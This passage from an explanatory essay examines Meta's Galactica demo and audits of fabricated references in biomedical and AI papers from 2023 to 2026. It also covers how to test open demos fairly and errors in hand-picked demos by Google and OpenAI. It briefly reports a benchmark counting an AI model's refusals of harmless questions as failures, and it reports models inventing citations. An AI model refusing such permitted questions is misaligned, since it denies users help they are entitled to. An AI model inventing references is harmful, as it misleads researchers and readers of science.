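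In Scientific American's *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous*, Marcus judged ChatGPT about as capable as Galactica of producing similar nonsense. He also thought it was too late to contain Galactica, because Meta had published both the model and the method, and anyone with the expertise and budget could repeat the work.

Several differences could explain why one demo closed and the other did not. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to follow instructions and presented it as a general chatbot, whereas Meta had promised a tool for science, where people expect accuracy. OpenAI also did not have Meta's reputation or a team that wanted to stop. These explanations all fit, and one pair of launches is not enough to tell which is right.

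ChatGPT had a clearer effect on marginal risk. From December 2022, anyone could get a plausible abstract or list of references from a free and much more popular service, so the Galactica website would have added little risk. Closing it therefore protected few people for long. But Meta could not have used this defence on 15 November, because ChatGPT was not yet available.

The same example shows a problem with judging releases by marginal risk. Each release becomes part of the existing risk for the next one, so every model in a long series can add very little by this measure while the total harm grows. Marginal risk is useful to a company deciding whether to release one model, but a journal that has to deal with the resulting manuscripts also needs to know the total harm.

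### Counting fabricated references

By 2026 researchers could measure part of that total by checking references, since a cited paper either exists or doesn't, and indexes cover most of the literature.

*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, audited almost 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to mid-February 2026, all held in the free archive PubMed Central. Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026) reports that 4,046 of the 97.1 million references the team could check were fabricated, and that these appeared in 2,810 papers. That is only about one reference in 24,000, but the share of affected papers rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

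Maxim Topaz, who led the audit, began it after a near miss. He had used an AI chatbot to polish a commentary and checked the references because he knew about hallucination, but the journal's editor still found one that did not exist. Topaz told the story to Lin Zichen (林姿辰, 2026), who reported it in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* ("Is AI creating a crisis in biomedical research?").

AI conference papers have higher rates of fabricated references. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, and found 100 fabricated references in 53 of them. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses this result. Three to five reviewers had read each of the 53 papers. A much smaller audit, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), examined 50 survey papers on AI and found 13 fabricated references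 in four of them.

| Papers checked | Share with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| Biomedical papers, 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| Biomedical papers, 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| Biomedical papers, first seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |
| NeurIPS 2025 (4,841 papers) | 1 in 91 |
| AI survey papers (50 papers) | 1 in 12 or 13 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the audits used different methods and survey papers have unusually long reference lists. But other counts in computing have also risen. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) checked every paper from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. They found nearly 300 papers with at least one fabricated reference, half of them at the most recent meeting. In research on computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 30 fabricated references in 14 papers, all from 2025 or later. The field's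 main US conference had 3 such references in 2025 and 17 in 2026. In one, the title and venue were real but all the listed authors were wrong.

### A larger estimate

The audits so far counted references that somebody had confirmed as fabricated. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated the number statistically from 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They searched for each cited title in several indexes, including Google Scholar. Some real references fail to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, and the failure rate was stable until late 2022. They treated any later rise above that rate as hallucination. For example, if 1% of titles failed to match before ChatGPT and 1.4% did afterwards, they would estimate a hallucination rate of 0.4%.

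By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, a preprint server used mainly for physics, mathematics and computer science. It was 0.21% on the biology server bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, an archive for social science and law. The total for 2025 was 146,932 fabricated references.

For PubMed Central alone, Zhao and colleagues estimated 8,140 hallucinated references in August 2025, twice as many in one month as the *Lancet* audit found in more than three years. The *Lancet* figure is probably much too low. *Practical Neurology* notes that the audit left out references without a PubMed identifier, which most genuine biomedical papers have but an invented one may well lack. The *Lancet* team also checked how often its system was right when it flagged a reference, but not how many fabrications it missed. Zhao and colleagues tried to filter out non-academic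 material, but their estimate could still be too high if authors began to cite more sources that the indexes don't cover, since these would count as hallucinations too.

In both audits, the sharpest rise came in mid-2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT appeared. Topaz attributes the delay to the 100 to 200 days a biomedical paper usually takes from submission to publication. This does not explain why preprints, which go online within days, show the same delay. Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that the rise came with AI search and research assistants, which gather references automatically, but they did not test this.

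### How the predictions held up

Black's forecast about honest or careless users has held up best. Zhao and colleagues found that most affected papers contain only a few fabricated references among many real ones, as one would expect from authors who accept a chatbot's suggestions without checking them all. Small teams and authors with few earlier publications are overrepresented. In the audit of 50 AI surveys, by contrast, two papers accounted for 11 of the 13 fabrications. That sample is too small to overturn the larger pattern, but it shows that a few authors are much more careless than the rest.

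His prediction about credit for unwritten papers has also come true. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports that an editor wrote to Sarah Richardson, a professor, about a hallucinated citation involving her work. Many of the names in hallucinated arXiv references belonged to nobody, but Zhao and colleagues matched others to real researchers. Those researchers had published 68.8% more papers than the researchers named in comparable genuine references.

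There is some evidence that authors then copy false references from each other. Google Scholar may create an entry, marked as a citation, for a cited work that it cannot match to a document. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, describes how an invented paper can acquire such an entry and then look real to someone who searches for it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries for works that other papers already cited but that the team could not link to any publication. Searching for a title is therefore a less reliable way to check that a paper exists than it was in 2022.

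Marcus was right that the volume of misinformation would rise, at least for fabricated references. These audits do not test his wider claim, which also covered politics and medical advice. They also do not measure whether fabricated references have made people trust science less.

The evidence on paper mills is harder to interpret. Topaz described 11 papers that one journal published within a year, all with the same two names among their authors. They contained 15 fabricated references and covered several unrelated fields, which suggests bulk production. Another paper, on a surgical topic, had 18 fabricated references among the 30 that his team checked. In separate work at the University of Surrey in 2025, Tulsi Suchak and colleagues counted formulaic papers based on a public US health survey, each linking one factor to one disease. They found about 4 a year from 2014 to 2021 and 190 in roughly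 the first nine months of 2024. Language models make such papers quicker to write, but so do templates, and the study could not show that a model had written them.

LeCun's observation that misuse had largely not happened was fair when he made it, but it was a poor guide to the next three years because it concerned deliberate harm. Much of the damage since then seems to have come from people using the models for help with their references.

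### Rules and their enforcement

LeCun's other principle, that authors are responsible, has become the standard rule. Sabine Kleinert, a deputy editor of *The Lancet*, told Lin Zichen (林姿辰, 2026) in *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编* ("Pursuing 'ghost references'") that the journal holds authors responsible for the accuracy of their references. If editors find inappropriate hallucinated references, they reject the paper, even if they were initially inclined to accept it, and in widespread cases they may contact the authors' institution. Software screens new submissions for references that no database contains, but Kleinert said current tools cannot reliably recognize the most realistic fakes.

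Other journals have retracted papers whose authors used generative AI. In July 2026 *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, withdrew a commentary on the ageing brain after most of its references, more than ten, could not be found. Li and Mei (李 and 梅, 2026), in *谁的锅？* ("Whose fault is it?"), report the authors' explanation that they had asked Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose assistant, to turn a list of PubMed identifiers into formatted references. An ordinary database lookup does this without generating anything. *PNAS* also objected to a figure made with AI. In May the *Journal of Medical Ethics* had retracted an article by an American high-school student who had used generative AI to find and understand his sources. The journal said there was also evidence of manipulated peer review.

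The *Science* family of journals also checks references automatically, and a spokesperson said it had found no fabricated ones in its published papers. ICLR, another large machine learning conference, told authors before its 2026 edition that they had to disclose their use of language models and were responsible for the results. It said it could reject papers without review if they broke these rules. In late 2025, arXiv stopped accepting most computer science review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already reviewed them. It has since introduced its first sanctions over fabricated references, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*.

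Enforcement is much weaker than the rules. At the time of the *Lancet* audit, journals had not corrected or retracted 98.4% of the affected papers. In November 2025, for example, the *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* published a paper citing a nonexistent *Nature* article attributed to a cofounder of Retraction Watch, a website that tracks retractions. Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026) reports that the false citation was still there twelve months later.

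Zhao and colleagues measured how well the earlier filters work. They examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected and found that by August 2025 the hallucination rate in these was 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. The moderators do not systematically check references. They were evidently catching many bad papers, but an estimated 78.8% of the fabricated references still got through. In 2,241 biology preprints that later appeared in journals, 85.3% of the fabricated references remained in the published version.

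Review articles need particular attention because doctors use them when writing treatment guidelines. The *Lancet* audit found 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 review articles and 10.6 per 10,000 other papers. Reviews' longer reference lists may explain much of this gap. The audit did not measure whether fabricated references changed any guidelines, so the harm to patients remains unmeasured.

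Better models may reduce the number of invented references. Queen and Zou repeated the 2023 test with recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that these rarely invent references, though some other models still do. In a literature review, the model can choose which papers to cite, including famous ones. Models released in 2026 did much worse in the biomedical test that asked them for one particular missing reference from memory. Papers written with older tools will keep appearing for months, so the rate of invented references in published papers may keep rising after the models have improved.

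### Science models or general chatbots

None of this growth has a demonstrated link to Galactica. The cases with a named tool involve general assistants, such as Copilot in the *PNAS* retraction. Galactica's website was open for two days, and few people have the hardware to run the largest version. The steepest rise also began a year and a half after the demo closed, which suggests another cause.

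However, an invented title does not show which model generated it, so the audits cannot establish how many fabricated references came from each product. They also cannot establish that all of them came from AI. Topaz told Fortune (2026) that some did not, although he thought a strong association was very reasonable. Zhao and colleagues found higher hallucination rates in the arXiv subfields where abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing, with a correlation of 0.44. This supports the view that language models drive much of the rise. But people in fields where papers are written in a hurry might both use AI more and check references less, which would produce some of the same correlation.

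Black and Marcus were therefore mostly right about the kind of harm but wrong about its source. Even without a specialised model, scientists could get fabricated references from a general chatbot, which could supply them to far more people.

### What Meta changed

Joelle Pineau, then head of AI research at Meta, told VentureBeat a year later that Galactica was a research project and never a product. She said that Meta made a "low-key release", people got excited, and the gap between their expectations and the state of the research was too big. "Low-key" is a generous description, since the launch included a public website and Meta's chief scientist advertised it on Twitter. Pineau also said that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training. Its results on TruthfulQA are consistent with this, but low in absolute terms.

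Pineau accepted that Meta had "probably misjudged" the expectations. The company had released Galactica without a guide to responsible use, and later learned to publish such guides. She said that if she were doing it again, "we would just manage the release".

Meta released its next major language model, Llama, on 24 February 2023 without a public demo, and researchers had to fill out a form to get the model's parameters. When asked why, LeCun blamed the reaction to Galactica. He said people "threw vitriol at our face" and claimed Galactica would destroy the fabric of society.

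Meta's restriction on access to LLaMA lasted about a week. Someone then posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and anybody could get the model without filling in Meta's form. Limited access of the kind Ng had recommended can work while the developer keeps the parameters on its own servers, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. Meta had given copies to many outsiders, so a single leak was enough to end the trial. In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use.

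## What an open demo can and cannot show

Yann LeCun complained that people were judging Galactica by quick trials it was never meant for. Tests can be unfair to a model, so the complaint deserves an answer. It is easier to assess now that Ross Taylor, who led the project, has described how the team set up the demo and what it hoped to learn.

### Four conditions of a fair test

A test of a scientific assistant is fair if it meets four conditions:

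- The questions represent the work the assistant is meant for.
- The system runs in its intended configuration, with the model size, settings and tools that users will have.
- The testers count every result, including the successes.
- The judges know the subject well enough to recognize both wrong answers and right ones.

Few trials of Galactica met all four. The table compares four trials by outsiders with one of Meta's own tests.

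| Trial | Intended use | Configuration | All results counted | Competent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki articles on a physics experiment and the transit of Venus | Yes | Meta's demo | Apparently | Mostly |
| Questions about 3D avatars | Yes | Meta's demo | No | Yes |
| Articles on crushed glass and bears in space | No | Meta's demo | No | Yes |
| Questions about laser physics | Yes | A smaller model | Not stated | Yes |
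| Meta's citation test | Yes | The team's own settings | Yes | Scored against real references |

Among the outsiders, Davis came closest to a fair test. He numbered his two queries, printed each output in full and listed what Galactica got right before what it got wrong. But he is a computer scientist, and he could not confirm what Galactica wrote about William Fairbank's part in the Gravity Probe B proposal. A historian of the project could have marked it correct.

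### Taylor's defence

Taylor disputes two of the conditions: the questions and the configuration. In the 2023 comment reproduced by Willison (2023), he wrote that the team had meant to share the base model "warts and all" and had put four disclaimers about hallucination on the demo. The team also wanted to know what scientific questions people would ask a language model, because these would help with further training. He said journalists instead "queried it outside its domain". He called this a free goal for the journalists and conceded that "we should have known better".

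Ross Taylor gave a longer account to Nathan Lambert in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*. He said the small team was competing with perhaps 200 people at OpenAI and wanted to be first. They thought a demo might be premature, but that it would bring in many prompts quickly. They also knew that people might not be ready for one, especially from Meta.

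Taylor said that citation had worked well in the team's own work and that the demo's settings caused the problem. The team had raised the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less probable tokens, to 0.7. This improved the general text but made the citations less accurate.

Taylor also thought that many users were "being malicious" when they prompted the demo for articles. Lambert recalled that Galactica handled open-ended requests well only if users wrote them as document headings, so a plain request for a poem about a sad goldfish would fail. Taylor enjoyed some of the results, including a theorem on finding a girlfriend, but felt that some people took it too far. Lambert sympathized and considered the backlash overblown, since nobody had yet settled what a language model demo should look like.

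This defence is partly right. Taylor and colleagues had advised against using Galactica for general knowledge, so a biography of Gary Marcus and the Wikipedia editors' request for an article about their newspaper were poor tests of a science model. They had also written that any production system would need another layer to verify the model's output. The demo did not have one, so its failures are weak evidence of what Galactica could have done with one.

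### What the launch promised

The launch material weakens this defence. Papers with Code announced that Galactica could summarize academic literature, solve maths problems and generate wiki articles. The website invited visitors to use it to find papers, get answers to scientific questions and write code, among other things. Emily Bender read this aloud on her podcast a week later and called it "not a hedged promise". LeCun himself had promised in a post that Galactica would produce a paper with references and formulas. He wrote that it "won't write papers automatically for you" only after criticism began.

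The Algorithmic Bridge compares developers who overstate a model's abilities to aircraft engineers who claim that a perfectly good plane can reach the Moon. Critics are entitled to test such a claim, even if nothing is wrong with the plane. By this standard, asking the model for a wiki article on the transit of Venus was a fair test.

Joelle Pineau, who headed AI research at Meta, later disputed what the claim had been. She told VentureBeat that people suddenly expected a product, "like you would use it to actually write your papers", and that this was "not the intent". But Taylor told Lambert the team had an agreement with Overleaf, an online platform where many scientists write their papers, to provide a "co-pilot for writing papers". An author who needed a citation could prompt for one. The plan also affected the research. Taylor said the team's main worry about citations was that the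 Overleaf tool would favour already famous papers.

The two accounts do not quite contradict each other. Pineau may have meant that the November release was a research project, while Taylor was describing a future product. A tool that suggests references is also less ambitious than one that writes the whole paper. However, LeCun described Galactica in February 2023 as "designed to help scientists write scientific papers". Whatever Meta intended for the demo, asking Galactica for a reference in the middle of a scientific text was a fair test, because the team planned to offer that service.

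The developers also chose the temperature. Galactica puts markers around each citation, so the software could in principle have used a low temperature between the markers and a higher one elsewhere. Users had no reason to suspect that a setting chosen to improve the prose was making the references worse.

The temperature setting cannot explain all the false references, because lowering it cannot help with papers the model never learned. Taylor gave no figures for the difference the setting made. Anyone with enough computing power could measure it by running the same prompts through the downloadable model at temperatures of 0 and 0.7.

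### Specialists and trick questions

The complaint about hostile prompts does not apply to the specialists. Michael Black and the two researchers who wrote for The Conversation asked about their own research areas. Janelle Shane, who writes AI Weirdness, asked both absurd and serious questions, and her post is useful here because it separates the two.

Her absurd prompts included the start of a sentence about the number of giraffes that have flown on lunar missions. Galactica continued with 28, of which 13 had been on Mars. It also gave the output of the largest nuclear reactor made entirely of cheese as 160 megawatts. She rejected the charge of misuse, arguing that people searching for something have to say what they are looking for, and that a model that returns it whether or not it exists is a problem for research.

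Scientists sometimes unknowingly ask questions with false premises. A doctor might ask for the trial that showed a drug to be safe in pregnancy when nobody has run one. Trick questions are therefore a relevant test, but a model's error rate on them is a poor guide to its error rate on ordinary questions. Shane's format also made it difficult for a base model to reject a false premise, because the natural way to complete a sentence that breaks off after "is currently" is with a number.

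Her serious questions were about fields she knew. Galactica gave the record output of a room-temperature microwave laser as about 11 watts, which is roughly a billion times too high. It also gave a 3-micrometre plastic sphere as the largest object ever levitated with a single laser beam, although researchers routinely levitate spheres that size and larger.

These questions were fair, but the configuration wasn't, because Meta had closed the demo and she had to use a smaller model. Larger models are much better at this kind of recall. When Taylor and colleagues asked their models for well-known equations, the one with 1.3 billion parameters got 20.5% right and the largest got 68.2%.

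That equation test is part of the best reply to Taylor's defence, because his own team ran it. They asked their models for 434 equations by name, from chemistry, mathematics, physics, statistics and economics, and checked the answers by hand. The largest model got 83.5% right in mathematics, its best subject, and 36.4% in economics, its worst. In other tests, it completed 43.1% of chemical reactions correctly, assigned 29.4% of minerals to the right group and placed 24.2% of galaxy clusters in the right constellation.

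In these tests, the developers chose the questions and settings, knew the correct answers and counted every response. Galactica mostly did better than larger general-purpose models, but it still got about a third of the equations and more than half of the reactions wrong. These figures were already in the paper on the day of the launch. The tests measured recall, not article writing, so the percentages don't carry over to the demo. They do show that Galactica could state false science without hostile users or a high temperature.

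### What posted failures say about the error rate

Most of what the public saw of Galactica was a selection of failures. Suppose each answer has the same probability *p* of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance of at least one failure in *n* tries is then

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a model has an error rate of 5%, the chance of at least one error in 100 independent tries is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Even a fairly reliable model will therefore almost certainly make at least one error when a small crowd tries it.

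| True error rate | Chance of at least one failure in 100 tries | Failures expected in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 10 |
| 1% | 63.4% | 100 |
| 5% | 99.4% | 500 |
| 20% | almost 100% | 2,000 |

Suppose the public makes 10,000 tries and the ten most striking failures spread online. People who follow the story see ten failures whether the model is wrong once in a thousand answers or once in five. The posts show that errors exist and what they can look like, but reveal almost nothing about how common they are. People rarely post dull successes or harmless misses. Taylor recalled, for example, that when Galactica could not identify which paper to cite, it sometimes cited a general review of the subject, which might have been quite useful to a reader.

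A tester who reports every try provides much better evidence. If the true error rate were 20%, the probability of five wrong answers out of five would be 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003. The usual statistical standard rules out any error rate that would produce such a result less than 5% of the time, so five out of five is evidence that the error rate on such questions is above 55%.

Both articles that Davis published from his trials contained false statements. If he published everything he tried, then by the same standard the share of articles with false statements is above 22%. Black wrote that Galactica was wrong or biased "in all cases", which would be stronger evidence if he had said how many cases there were.

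Even complete reports can mislead if only some testers publish them. With a true error rate of 20%, about one tester in 3,000 would get five wrong answers in a row by chance, and that tester would have the most striking result to publish. The calculation holds only if the tester decided to publish before seeing the results and the answers are independent. They may not be independent if all five questions cover one narrow topic, because the model may get them all wrong for the same reason.

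Testers also have to decide what to count. Both of Davis's articles contained errors, so the error rate per article was 100%, but his lists have six points that Galactica got right and seven that it got wrong. A critic could quote the first result and a supporter the second.

The error rate in an open demo also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a model is wrong on 20% of ordinary scientific questions and 90% of trick questions. If a tenth of the questions are tricks, its overall error rate is 27%. If a few funny posts then attract more people who want to trick the model, and half the questions become tricks, the rate rises to 55% with no change in the model.

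### Best-case and dependable performance

The same model can look good or bad depending on how many attempts it gets and which of them people see. Taylor gave Lambert an example from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. Galactica solved about 48% of the problems with one attempt at each. When the team gave it 100 attempts at each problem, it produced at least one correct answer for 98% of the problems.

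The 98% is a best-case figure. If the model solves a problem only once in 25 tries, there is still a 98% chance that at least one of 100 attempts will be right. Someone who showed only the best or only the worst attempts could make Galactica look nearly perfect at school mathematics or unable to do it at all.

Taylor concluded that the model could already answer the problems but was "simply not reliable", so developers should work on ways to pick out the good attempts. This is a reasonable reading, but the answer to each problem is a single number, so some of the right answers may have come from bad reasoning. The team had also included GSM8K's training problems in Galactica's corpus, so the model had already been trained on similar questions.

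The value of the best case depends on whether anything can identify the correct attempt. A program such as Lean can find the one valid formal proof among a hundred attempts, so the failures only use up computing time. Nobody had such a checker for a wiki article on Gravity Probe B. A visitor to the demo saw one attempt and had to judge it unaided, so the single-try figure was the relevant one.

A researcher who relies on an assistant every day needs still more, because the assistant has to be right repeatedly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 18 recent models. Its Google team wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups, each with an original and three close variants.

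Each model answered every question six times. From the number of right answers, the team calculated the chance that four attempts picked from the six would all be right. If a model is right five times out of six, its single-attempt score is 83%. There are 15 ways to pick four attempts from six, and only 5 of them include no wrong answer, so its four-attempt score is 33%. For the strictest measure, the team multiplied the four-attempt scores for the four questions in a group, which gives the chance that all 16 attempts are right.

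| Model | Right at one try | Right in all 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

These five models did best, scoring 96% to 98% on single tries and averaging 86% on the strict measure. All five got at least one right answer in 16 attempts on every group. Further down the ranking, small differences on single tries became large when every attempt had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5's gap behind GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, grew from 6.6 to 29.4 percentage points.

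Errors cluster on certain questions. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on a single try. If its errors were independent, it would have only a 70% chance of giving 16 right answers in a row, but it reached 92.4% because almost all its errors fell on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six attempts, and the other half from questions where its answers varied.

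*Humanity's First Exam* also has to meet the four conditions. Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that do not represent everyday use. They began with failures that people had shared on social media, sorted them by the skill involved and wrote new questions for each skill. They kept a question only if at least one model from a small panel failed it at least once in four tries. The scores therefore probably understate how reliable the models are on ordinary easy questions, although 16 of the 18 models came out after the team finished collecting the questions.

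Reasoning effort made a large difference to the scores. The table shows each model at the highest effort the team tested, without search or other tools. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra fell from 92.4% to 74.3% on the strict measure, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell from 67.6% to 35.3%. A tester who left the setting on low could honestly report much worse results. The Galactica demo similarly ran with a setting that hurt the model's citations.

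The team scored every response and counted refusals as failures because the questions were harmless. Without that rule, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored about four points higher. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded the responses against reference answers. The team also had a competitor's model review the answers marked wrong, and it flagged only 3% of them as possibly right.

The 86% does not prove that the models are less dependable than people. People answered the original questions only once, not 16 times in a row. Working without calculators, they were right 90.8% of the time, and the team had already removed the questions that people found hard.

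The results are also better evidence of how models read pictures than of how they write about science. Visual errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a position, made up 73% of the wrong answers. On text-only groups, the nine best models scored 83% to 97% on the strict measure. The weakness with pictures would affect a scientific assistant that reads graphs, but might not affect one that only suggests references.

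### Claims that a demo can refute

One counterexample refutes a claim about every case. LeCun promised in his post that anyone who typed in a text would get relevant references, and a single invented paper attributed to Albert Pumarola disproved this. The demo's refusal to answer a question about AIDS proved that its content filter blocked some legitimate science, but not how often. Taylor told Lambert that blocking certain words offended people when it also caught harmless uses, so the team faced criticism with or without a filter.

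Successes can also refute critics' sweeping claims. The Algorithmic Bridge called Galactica great at generating made-up facts that sound scientific, "but nothing else". Davis's list of correct statements shows that this went too far.

Testers must count errors to say how often a model is wrong, and they need a larger sample to support a comparison such as Pineau's claim that Galactica hallucinated less than other models. They would need to ask each model about 900 questions to distinguish an error rate of 15% from one of 20% with reasonable confidence, or fewer if both models answered the same questions. A collection of screenshots cannot support such a comparison, because people post failures of a famous model more eagerly than those of an obscure one.

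A demo cannot show how well an improved version would work. The failures of November 2022 are good evidence that the website, as launched, was not a dependable source of scientific articles, but weak evidence about a model with a lower temperature, checked references and further training. Much of the quarrel between LeCun and his critics came from mixing up these two questions, because he was defending a line of research while they were testing a website.

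The public reaction does not measure how often Galactica was wrong either. Taylor doubted that a better model would have fared better, because people still associated Meta with the 2016 US election. He thought the launch would sometimes have succeeded if history could be rerun. He also hinted at reasons for the withdrawal that he might not be free to discuss. If he is right, the outcry and the withdrawal are weak evidence of the model's error rate.

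### What a record of users' questions would add

An open demo makes a much better test possible, because the developer can record every question and answer. Specialists could then grade a random sample. If they graded 400 answers and found 20% wrong, the true error rate across all the answers would probably be within about 4 percentage points of 20%. This margin depends on the sample size and would be almost the same whether the public asked ten thousand questions or ten million.

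Before anyone looks at the answers, someone should sort the sampled questions into intended uses, questions outside the model's domain, and deliberate tricks. The developer could then report an error rate for each group. This would address Taylor's complaint about journalists without discarding their questions, and it would stop a developer from deciding afterwards that every embarrassing prompt did not count.

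The developer should also record the temperature and other settings, and run some of the questions several times to separate errors that change between attempts from those that appear every time.

Sampling is a poor way to find rare failures. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, graders would have to check about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing one. An excited crowd makes far more attempts than that and tries things a developer would not think of. Public posts are therefore a good way to find kinds of failure, and researchers can then measure how common each kind is by grading a sample. *Humanity's First Exam* did this, starting from publicly shared failures and then counting the results on new questions.

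The people who visit a demo in its first two days may not resemble those who would use the finished tool. A limited trial like the one Andrew Ng proposed in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* would attract more typical questions, such as those from scientists writing real papers, but fewer attempts at abuse. Researchers may enter unpublished ideas, so the developer would need their permission before showing the questions to outside graders.

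Error rates don't measure what users do with the answers. Bender asked LeCun whether Meta had run any user studies. She wondered whether a tired researcher, writing in a second language just before a deadline, could tell if the generated text expressed what they meant. A study could give such writers a draft with known errors and count how many they correct. Neither a public demo nor a graded sample would provide that count.

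Meta was well placed to at least count the errors, since the team opened the demo partly to collect prompts. Taylor mentions no error rate from those two days in either of his accounts. If Meta kept the prompts, specialists could still rerun a sample at either temperature and grade the output, because the model remains available.

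## Demos in which the developer chooses what to show

A developer who chooses which answers to show has every reason to pick good ones, whereas the public prefers to spread the bad answers from open demos. A model that usually fails can therefore look reliable in a selected demo, because its failures stay private. Some developers have nevertheless included false statements in examples they picked themselves.

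### Errors in hand-picked examples

On 6 February 2023, Google announced Bard, its competitor to ChatGPT, with an advertisement that showed the chatbot answering a single question. The user asked for discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope to share with a nine-year-old, and Bard replied, among other things, that the telescope had taken the very first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Astronomers using the Very Large Telescope in Chile had taken the first such picture in 2004, seventeen years before Webb's launch. Several astronomers pointed out the error on Twitter, and Reuters reported it on 8 February. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value that day.

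Bard's false sentence was close to a true one. In September 2022, NASA had announced Webb's first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which is easily confused with the first such picture by any telescope. Most readers would have no reason to doubt either version. A single web search would have exposed the error, so the advertisement shows that Google checked it poorly, but not how often Bard was wrong.

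OpenAI made a similar mistake when it launched GPT-5 in a live broadcast on 7 August 2025. A presenter asked the model for a refresher on the Bernoulli effect and why aircraft are shaped as they are. GPT-5 gave a popular but wrong explanation of lift, that air moves faster above a wing because it must cover a longer, curved path in the same time as the air below. Viewers who knew some aerodynamics objected online.

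Bernoulli's principle, that pressure falls where a steady flow of air speeds up, is sound. But nothing makes the two streams arrive at the back of the wing together, and the air above usually arrives first. Equal arrival times would also produce far too little lift. Suppose a 1,100 kg plane with 16 square metres of wing flies at 60 metres per second, and the path over the wing is 2% longer than the path under it. If the air above moved only 2% faster, the pressure difference would be about 87 pascals, but the plane needs about 670 to stay up.

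The same broadcast included a chart in which the bar for 52.8% was taller than the bar for 69.1%. Viewers noticed at once, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted the mistake. Anyone could see the error because the bars contradicted their labels, but the explanation of lift looked right to people who had learned it at school.

In the third case, the false claim came from OpenAI's staff, not the model. The mathematician Paul Erdős left many open problems, which Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. According to Mentat's *The redemption proof*, Bloom pointed out within days that the model had found solutions that were already published. Demis Hassabis, head of the rival lab Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and the executive deleted his post.

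OpenAI's staff presented a literature search as a discovery. Bloom's site listed a problem as open if he did not know of a solution, so a listed problem might already have been solved. Finding a forgotten paper is useful work for a scientific assistant, and the model may have done it correctly.

Seven months later, in May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Bloom and other mathematicians put their names to a paper verifying the result. Quanta Magazine calls it the first historically significant proof by an AI model and reports that mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks.

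### Ten results from an unknown number of attempts

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten more results, from an internal version of its next major model, Astra. They included new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space, the first proof that non-sofic groups exist, and solutions to three more Erdős problems. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 in total. People used the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and it then formalized each argument in Lean, so the ten results are proved.

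OpenAI called the ten "a selection" but did not say how many problems the model had tried. Willison (2026) noticed this on the day of the announcement. A month later, theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, passed on a rumour that the team had tried about 500 problems, which would be a success rate of 2%.

The rumour is weak evidence, but it shows how much the missing number matters. The same ten proofs could come from a model that solves every problem or one that solves one in fifty. In the second case, at $200 per solution, the 500 attempts would cost $100,000 if failures used as many tokens as successes. The ten theorems would be equally true and important either way, but a mathematician deciding whether to try the model on a problem would want to know how often it succeeds.

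Mathematicians' main complaint was about credit. OpenAI originally announced that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Howlett reports objections to this in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University said the sphere-packing proof depends on an argument he and a collaborator published in 2016, and that the manuscript presented it as original. He accused OpenAI of effectively plagiarizing his research and thought the problem was systematic.

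Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, objected to the way OpenAI described the result on non-sofic groups. A group is a set of objects that combine according to certain rules, and it is sofic if simpler, finite groups can approximate it in a particular way. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic. He thought human researchers had not reached a dead end, because the key step in Astra's proof combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, a co-author of both papers, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

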